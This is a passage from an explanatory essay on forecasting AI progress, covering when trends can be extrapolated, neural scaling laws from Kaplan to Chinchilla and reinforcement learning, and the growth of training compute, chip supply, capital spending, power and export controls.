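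Goodhart's law fits less well. The number of transistors on a chip remained a good measure of chip density after it became a target, because the only way to raise the number is to make more transistors. It was a much poorer guide to price, which for memory chips fell by anywhere from 12% to 64% a year. Moore's law also stayed steady partly because its meaning changed. Mollick shows that it began as a statement about the cheapest way to make a component, later described the density of memory chips, and then came to include processor speed. He considers it a series of different laws that replaced one another.

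### Counting cases

Recurrence depends on the number of independent, comparable cases, not the number of data points. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of about 26 months. The chips are good evidence of the pace in those years, but little evidence of how long such a trend lasts. They came from one industry with shared equipment and customers, so they count as a single case for that question.

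Statisticians can put a number on the loss. If each of n observations has correlation ρ with every other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With n = 43 and ρ = 0.5, that is about two. A thousand observations with the same correlation would still be worth only two.

Counting cases also requires choosing a reference class, the group of cases to which the trend belongs, and different classes can give opposite answers. People who expect AI progress to level off point to epidemics and other processes that followed an S-shaped curve. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds with solar power and falling birth rates, trends that continued even though official forecasters kept predicting they would flatten. Both lists are accurate, but people picked the examples after seeing how they turned out. A better class contains trends that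 share the mechanism likely to end the one in question, and the forecaster should choose it before looking at the outcomes.

### Four examples

Eclipses, Popper's example, meet all three conditions. Forecasting an eclipse does not affect the Moon's motion, and astronomers can check their methods against a long record of past eclipses.

An epidemic meets the conditions of isolation and recurrence only in part. If each patient infects R others when everyone is susceptible, each infects about R·s others when only a share s of people is still susceptible. With R = 3, new infections start to decline once s falls below one third. This feedback is strong, but epidemiologists know it from many past epidemics, so they can predict the slowdown before any sign of it appears in the data. They can't count on isolation, because people avoid one another when cases rise. An unconditional forecast may be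 good for a few weeks, but a longer one has to be conditional on how people behave.

**Air-speed records** follow a changing rule and offer few cases. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine, each of which improved steadily until it approached its limit. A forecast that used propellers as the reference class would have wrongly predicted that the record would level off when propellers did. Using the whole record would have correctly predicted a further rise, which came with jets. A good engineer could have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, but whether anyone would pay for something faster depended on money and regulation. Nobody did, and the record has stood since 1976.

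A single treaty negotiation has no series of past values to extrapolate. The forecaster can look up how often similar talks succeeded, but the rate depends on whether "similar" means the same subject, the same countries or the same deadline. The negotiators may also read the forecast and react to it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how political actors can revise their strategy in response to a public prediction-market price because they take it for an informed consensus. In *Predictions*, Little suggests reasoning from what the parties want and believe, and giving probabilities for a range of outcomes.

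### Three questions for any AI trend

These cases suggest three questions to ask before extending a line on a chart of AI progress.

1. What exactly must stay constant? It could be a level, a growth rate, or a relation such as the one between compute and error.
2. What outside the series, or in people's response to it, could change that? Candidates include a recession, an export ban, a developer who trains for the test, and AI that speeds up its own development.
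3. How many comparable cases exist? A count of models or test results doesn't answer this if they all come from the same few companies in the same few years.

A trend can be safe to extrapolate over a short period but not over a longer one. Suppose a forecaster in the mid-1990s assumed that a new chip generation would arrive every three years, each doubling the number of components per unit of area, and that the industry immediately switched to a two-year cycle. After three years, the forecast would be a 2-fold increase in density and the true increase about 2.8-fold, a modest error. After nine years, the forecast would be 8-fold and the true increase about 23-fold. Similarly, AI developers have already ordered many of next year's chips, but the decisions that will set the pace in ten years have not been made.

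Even a short-range extrapolation can fail when people expect a change. In Lucas's example, people who know that an income-tax surcharge is temporary keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately. Similarly, chip buyers who hear that an export ban is coming may stockpile, which could break the sales trend before the ban starts.

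## Scaling laws: predicting a model's error from its training compute

Developers usually get only one attempt at a very large training run, so they want to know beforehand how good the model will be. Scaling laws let them estimate this from small, cheap runs. These laws come closer to meeting Popper's conditions than any other AI trend, because researchers can hold the training method fixed and repeat the experiment at many sizes.

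### The formula

Scaling laws predict a measure of error called the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of e^(−2), or about 14%.

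The basic law, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

- C is the training compute. (The same formula also works with model size or the amount of data in its place.)
- L(C) is the loss on text that the model did not see in training.
- L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Text is partly unpredictable, and no reader can always guess the next word.
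- A is a constant that sets the size of the reducible error, the part above the floor.
- α is the exponent, which sets how fast the reducible error shrinks as compute grows.

With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

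### The first law and its missing floor

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web. The loss fell as a power of model size, data or compute when neither of the other two was limiting performance. The power law for compute had an exponent of 0.050 and held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its number of layers, made very little difference.

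Kaplan and colleagues fitted this law without a floor, although they noted that the improvement must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They therefore calculated their figure of 0.050 as if the whole loss were reducible.

The missing floor is hard to notice within the fitted range but can matter a great deal outside it. Suppose the true law is L = 1.5 + 1.5·C^(−0.1), with C counted in multiples of the smallest run. A researcher with runs up to C = 10,000 who fits a power law without a floor through the two end points gets L = 3·C^(−0.039). The two curves differ by less than 3% over that range. But at C = 100 million, the fitted curve gives 1.47, which is impossible because it is below the floor of 1.5.

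*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in six Pythia models trained on the same text. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which also estimated the compute exponent at about 0.05, got very similar values with and without a floor.

### The Chinchilla correction

The compute for a training run is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a large model on little text and a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the text. The large models of the next two years fitted this pattern. GPT-3 had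 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

A DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best division. One of their three methods was to fit a loss with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

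The middle term shrinks only with a bigger model and the last one only with more text, so a developer who puts nearly all the compute into either model size or text gains little. All three methods implied that the two should grow in about equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

The earlier advice went wrong largely because of how Kaplan and colleagues handled the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. Developers normally shrink it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens and the same schedule, then estimated what a model would achieve with less text from its loss partway through, when the adjustments were still large. A model does better if its schedule is timed to end at that point, so they underestimated what shorter runs could achieve.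 Most of their models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation curves slightly at larger sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law, which implied that the ideal model for Gopher's compute budget had 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a model with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

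Kaplan's measurements were sound, but the experimenters held fixed a setting that should have varied, which is a general weakness of controlled experiments of this kind. The mistake was also hard to see from the data alone. *Algorithmic progress in language models* plotted the two laws together and found that they diverged strongly only below about 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22 FLOP.

The corrected law is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.50 by one method and C^0.46 by another. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the first exponent gives a model 100 times larger and the second gives one 69 times larger. The error ranges they reported for the two exponents do not overlap, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication that partly rebuilt their data, argues that those ranges were too narrow.

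### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known prediction from a scaling law. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which recovered the data points from OpenAI's chart, estimates that they span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so OpenAI fitted the curve over about six and extrapolated it over about four.

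Extrapolating a scaling law over a 10,000-fold increase in compute is fairly safe because the exponent α is small. If the true α is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.055, the forecast of the reducible error is only 4.5% too low. The small exponent also makes it much harder to estimate how much compute a developer needs to reach a given loss, because a tiny change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. In this example, reaching the predicted loss would take 2.5 times as much compute as estimated.

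OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, which is more useful to know than its loss. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered them before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate or nearly so for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

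Other abilities remained hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these laws concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers of reasoning models add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. In this stage, the model learns from its own output, which changes as it learns. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning "inherently non-stationary".

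Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a law. They predicted the share of problems that a model solves, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the results followed it closely. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%, but the actual results levelled off near 65%.

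This test was easier than it sounds, because the prediction was mostly that a nearly flat curve would stay flat. With the fitted values (C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and would make 98% by 100,000. The result is still better than that of some other training recipes, whose performance broke down after a few thousand hours. The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

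Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to performance on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) tested whether such laws carry over to other kinds of task. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and coding, and extended both runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both laws fitted the early data almost perfectly, but the simpler one did better for the mathematics-only model and the S-shaped one did better for the mixed model. Predictions were reliable on mathematics tests but much less reliable on coding and planning.

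Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in compute but studied only two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their laws for the best model size and settings worked well enough to guide a Craftax run that reached 54.0% of the maximum score, against a previous best of 20.6%. The average score extrapolated poorly. An Elo rating, based on how often one trained agent outscored another in the same game, extrapolated much better, though after a 100-fold increase in compute the extrapolated rating was about 80 points too high in both games.

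| Prediction | Compute beyond the fitted range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss on unseen code | 10,000 times | Accurate |
| OpenAI: GPT-4's success on programming problems | 1,000 times | Accurate for most groups, with the 15 hardest problems left out |
| Khatri and colleagues: mathematics problems solved | 2 times | Accurate, on a nearly flat part of the curve |
| Cheng and colleagues: several kinds of test | Nearly 2 times | Reliable in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |
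| Zheng and colleagues: Elo rating in two games | 100 times | About 80 points too high |

Reinforcement-learning laws therefore apply less widely than those for pretraining. Each holds for one recipe on one kind of problem, and researchers have tested them on language models over much narrower ranges of compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers every setting. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were dropping one skill, fighting enemies, to learn another, finding the entrance to the dungeon, and that replacing a skill requires less extra capacity than adding one.

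### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also improve results after training by spending more compute on each answer. The simplest way is to let the model try a problem N times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. For a single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate over many problems falls more slowly, because a few very hard problems eventually account for most of the failures. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after N attempts is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses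 this kind of argument to explain the power laws observed in repeated attempts.

For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the success rate over repeated attempts is about as predictable as anything in AI, since attempts are easy to repeat and nothing outside affects them. But very small success rates are hard to estimate. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and the problem then looks the same as one the model cannot solve at all.

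The curve also changes when the developer trains the model further. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the share of problems solved on one attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the model rarely succeeded before this training, the share solved on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. More attempts also help only if something can pick out the correct answer. A program can check code against tests, but few tasks have such a check.

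Compute can also go toward longer reasoning. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on an answer's length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly but its ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%. This single comparison is not enough to establish a law.

### What has to stay constant

A pretraining law holds only while the method stays the same, including the kind of text, the training schedule and how compute is divided between model size and data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's networks set the exponents, and that better data or designs change only the constants. If they are right, a better method shifts the curve without changing its slope, and the law is more robust to such changes than it seems. *From Approximation to Emergence* is more cautious, noting that slopes differ between experimental regimes and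 treating the law as a local description of the data.

Within the experiment, this relation is very well isolated, because the experimenter decides what goes in and outside events are unlikely to disturb it. The law is a conditional prediction in Popper's sense, and one of its conditions is a sufficient supply of new text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and they trained all of their own models without repeating any text.

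Researchers have tested scaling laws many times at small scale, where they can train hundreds of models, but much less at the frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and each new record run is the first of its size. Forecasters therefore rely on small runs being a fair guide to large ones, which has been true for pretraining so far.

The formula does not predict whether anyone will pay for the next run. It can even be a reason not to pay, since a tenfold increase in cost removes only about 11% of the reducible error.

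### Error and useful ability

A smooth fall in a model's loss may not produce a smooth rise in the abilities most people care about, such as writing a working program.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If this is common, researchers can't use scaling laws to predict what the next model will be able to do.

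Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it scores q^10. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.1% to 3%, a barely visible change, while the same improvement in q from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts it to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden improvement largely became gradual.

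Later results support their explanation of many jumps. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming results by extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate. Taking the logarithm turns q^10 into 10·log q, which removes the sudden rise. Zheng and colleagues did something similar for games with Elo ratings.

Forecasting is still difficult with a smoother measure. Predicting when a model will become useful for a task requires finding q for that task, and the overall loss doesn't give its value. The logarithm of a success rate can only be estimated if small models sometimes succeed, which is why OpenAI left out the hardest problems. A change of scoring also can't explain every surprise. On Hindsight Neglect, for example, accuracy fell with model size before it rose. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still lists unexpected emergent capabilities among the things that make AI hard to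 anticipate, and cites both sides of the dispute.

The disagreement is now mainly about how often a suitable measure exists before the ability appears. If small models sometimes succeed at a task, a forecaster can often extrapolate the success rate over a large increase in compute. If they never succeed, there is no success rate to extrapolate, and a scaling law for loss predicts only that a larger model will be better at predicting text.

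## Training compute, chips and money

A scaling law predicts a model's error from the amount of compute used to train it. The amount developers use follows a separate trend, which depends on how many chips factories can make, how fast the chips improve and who is willing to pay for them.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the institute updated on 5 November 2026, gives most of the current growth rates.

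| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing power per dollar of chips, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

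Some of these figures can be checked against one another, because compute equals money multiplied by compute per dollar. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the 5 in the first row.

Some of these growth rates are known more precisely than others. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that training compute grows between 4 and 6 times a year. The data-centre rate is estimated from only ten record-breaking observations, and when Epoch AI added random errors to the data, the fitted growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The trend in chip sales has already broken once. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip met the demand that ChatGPT had created, and then growth slowed to 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

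### More chips, longer runs and better chips

The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. The growth rates of these three factors therefore multiply, but some can last much longer than others.

Better chips are the steadiest part of the growth in training compute. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years, while their launch prices doubled only about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore grew 1.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure from different data. This growth comes in spurts. Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell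 chips. A forecaster using only those first eighteen months would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. Both sources measure peak arithmetic speed, but the Nvidia study found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

Longer training runs cannot keep adding to the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) reports that the power frontier runs draw has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year and the energy they use by a factor of about 3, so the length of the runs must have grown by a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, a two-month run would become a one-year run in roughly five years. Developers have a good reason to stop well before that, because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake a run that takes too long. The report noted signs that frontier runs had already settled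 at around two months.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips. If runs stop getting longer and chips become 1.6 times faster each year, the number of chips in the largest run has to triple every year to keep compute growing fivefold. This growth in chip numbers is the part of the trend with the least reason to stay constant, because no law of engineering sets it and it depends on who is paying. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and that of the leading public ones by 1.9, and that companies' share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

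### Two trends that cannot both last

If quarterly chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total stock of chips soon grows at about the same rate, because chips sold in the past year make up most of it. The largest training run grows 5 times a year, so its share of the stock doubles every year. Starting from a share s, it reaches a share S after

t = log(S/s) / log(5/2.5) years

If a single training run starts with an assumed 1% of the world's AI chips and current trends continue, it would use all of them after 6.6 years. *AI in 2030* estimates a starting share of about 2.5%, which would shorten that time. An older Epoch AI estimate has the stock of chips growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would allow more time.

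| Starting share | Growth of the stock | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 times a year | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 times a year | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 3.3 times a year | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 2.5% | 3.3 times a year | 3.3 | 8.9 |

The 10% column gives the more realistic limit. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute for everything it did, including research and answering users.

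Developers are postponing the limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Multiplied by 1.49, the yearly growth in compute per dollar, that gives 4.5 to 6 times as much compute each year, enough to sustain the training trend for now. Once the developers' share stops rising, the largest training run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. The trends in training compute and chip stock therefore cannot both continue to 2035, however well each fits its own data.

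### The forecast of 2018

A faster trend has already ended. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, which classified images, and AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. OpenAI warned that past trends cannot show how long growth will last, but thought it could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon.

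Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much, or 1.4 × 10²³. Extending the trend from October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, gives 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in the first half of 2026. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 50,000. All the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025, running at full speed, would need about 19 years to perform 2.4 × 10³¹ operations. By December 2026 the gap is more than 150,000-fold, even assuming that the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4.

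The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI described it. By early 2021, the compute of the largest run had not even doubled.

OpenAI's own account of the growth helps to explain why. Between 2012 and 2014 most notable results used one to eight chips, and by 2017 researchers had learned to use very many in parallel. They could catch up with what they could already afford only once, so later growth had to come from better chips and bigger budgets. If chips give 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year, growth of 11.5 times requires spending to rise about 8 times a year. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 in the single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million, the bill would have reached $1.3 trillion in 2024, more than OpenAI's figure for the whole world's yearly hardware budget. This calculation was already possible in 2018, and within two months of OpenAI's account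 Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last.

The period that OpenAI fitted also mattered. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, so the fast growth was only six years old. A slower trend measured over a longer period did much better. *AI in 2030* reports that someone who, in 2020, extended the trend since 2010 of about 4 times a year would have predicted the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

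Extrapolating from a single company's training runs failed more recently. Each GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep this up. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Epoch AI's fivefold trend follows the five largest models, so one company's change of plan affects it much less.

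### The projection to 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is the most thorough attempt to extend the compute trend. It measures how fast each input has grown, works out what continued growth would require by 2030, and looks for obstacles that would stop it sooner. It estimates that, if growth continues, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The run would need a cluster of chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars and about 10 gigawatts of electricity, which only the largest power plants can produce.

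They judged that none of the limits clearly binds before 2030:

- **Data.** Developers could use up all public human-written text before 2030, but they can also train on images, video and text that models generate.
- **Chips.** Physics leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement, about ten years of progress at the current pace.
- **Power.** Developers can spread a run over several sites, and add solar panels with batteries or their own gas generators.
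- **Capital.** AI developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

This is a better method than extending a line alone, because the forecaster has to list the conditions the trend depends on. One weakness is that it tests these conditions one at a time, although the trend needs all of them to hold. If each of the four had an independent 85% chance of holding, the chance that all would hold would be only 52%.

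The other is in a footnote about the share of the world's chips that a frontier run uses. According to the report, this share is only about 2.5%, so runs have room to grow faster than the stock of chips, which grows 2.3-fold a year. But if runs grow 4-fold a year, a single run would use about 40% of the stock after five years, and at 5-fold a year it would need more chips than would exist. The upper half of the report's range for compute growth therefore fails the report's own check on chip supply unless chip production speeds up or runs become much longer.

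It treats investment as the largest uncertainty, since showing that a training run is affordable does not show that anyone will pay for it. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* adds that the leading AI companies spend most of their capital on improving their models instead of keeping a reserve, so their spending would slow if the supply of capital did.

### Borrowed money

For years the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending was growing 70% a year and the cash from their operations 23% a year. At those rates, spending would exceed operating cash from around the third quarter of 2026.

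The companies' combined capital spending overtook their cash from operations when forecast. In *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, the Chinese financial journalist 王 (2026) lists each company's free cash flow for that quarter, which is cash from operations minus capital spending. Amazon's was −$33.5 billion, Alphabet's −$9.1 billion, Meta's −$2.1 billion and Microsoft's +$18.6 billion. The combined shortfall was about $26 billion, before counting Oracle, whose spending had already overtaken its cash. The forecasts for single companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends had Alphabet crossing in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both crossed earlier. Some of the difference came from a one-off $5.2 billion European fine that Alphabet paid that quarter.

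Wall Street analysts forecast AI capital spending less accurately than the trend lines did. The Next Web (2026) reports that their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October the four largest spenders were planning to spend a combined $720–740 billion.

The successful forecast also describes the trend becoming more exposed to outside influences. While companies spent less than they earned, the trend depended mainly on their own decisions, but now it also depends on lenders and shareholders. According to FactSet (2026), the five companies are turning to debt, new shares and large leases to pay for the buildout. Reuters figures cited by The Next Web put the rise in their capital spending between 2025 and 2027 at about $534 billion. Investors can react quickly. Alphabet's shares fell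 by more than 12% in a day after its results, the largest such fall in its history.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth in computing power depends on outside money. Capital spending is growing 1.7 times a year and compute per dollar 1.49 times, which together give the 2.5-times annual growth in computing power sold. If the companies could raise no more outside money and their spending grew only as fast as their cash, at 1.23 times a year, computing power would grow about 1.8 times a year, assuming chips keep the same share of capital spending. This would be milder than a crash, in which spending would fall outright, but it would still be a structural break. For now there is no sign of one. The rating agency S&P, as 王 reports, expects the largest spenders' free cash flow to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, which assumes that they can keep borrowing.

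### Building times and electricity

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, which makes the near future easier to forecast. Most of the giant sites that will open by late 2028 are already under construction or have at least applied for permits. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, until the second half of 2027. Two larger sites should then bring the record size back to its trend by early 2028. Extrapolating the trend alone would miss this pause of about a year. More than about two years ahead, forecasters can only extrapolate the trend.

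Sites can also open late. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Electricity is one reason to expect more delays. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, comparable to New York State. Grid operators and local authorities decide how fast that can grow, and chip sales data do not reflect their decisions.

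### Export controls and the gap with China

US export rules show how an outside shock can break a trend. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China under those rules. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, spending on it rose steadily from $1.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $4.43 billion a year later. A straight line through those figures gives about $5.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, but the actual figure was $0.21 billion, because Washington had tightened the rules that April. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter it reported in August 2025.

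World spending on AI chips rose from about $42 billion to $51 billion over the same two quarters. The shock destroyed one series but barely affected the total, because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. How much such a decision affects a trend depends on how much the trend covers, so a world forecast can stay accurate after a decision that makes one country's forecast wrong.

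For China the rules matter much more. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 5% to 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, depending on which Epoch AI estimate for Colossus 2 is used. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about 4% of the 3.7 million that Meta's Hyperion site should have by then on present plans.

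The main obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can use 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so the total gap narrows much more slowly than the memory gap.

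A policy change could overturn this projection within a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of compute:

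Y = F(A · C)

In the second, methods improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It settles down only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, in percentage terms. If developers also keep the split between training and experiments constant, the two equations combine into

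growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. Compute therefore counts twice, once in training and once by paying for the experiments that improve the methods. If its growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

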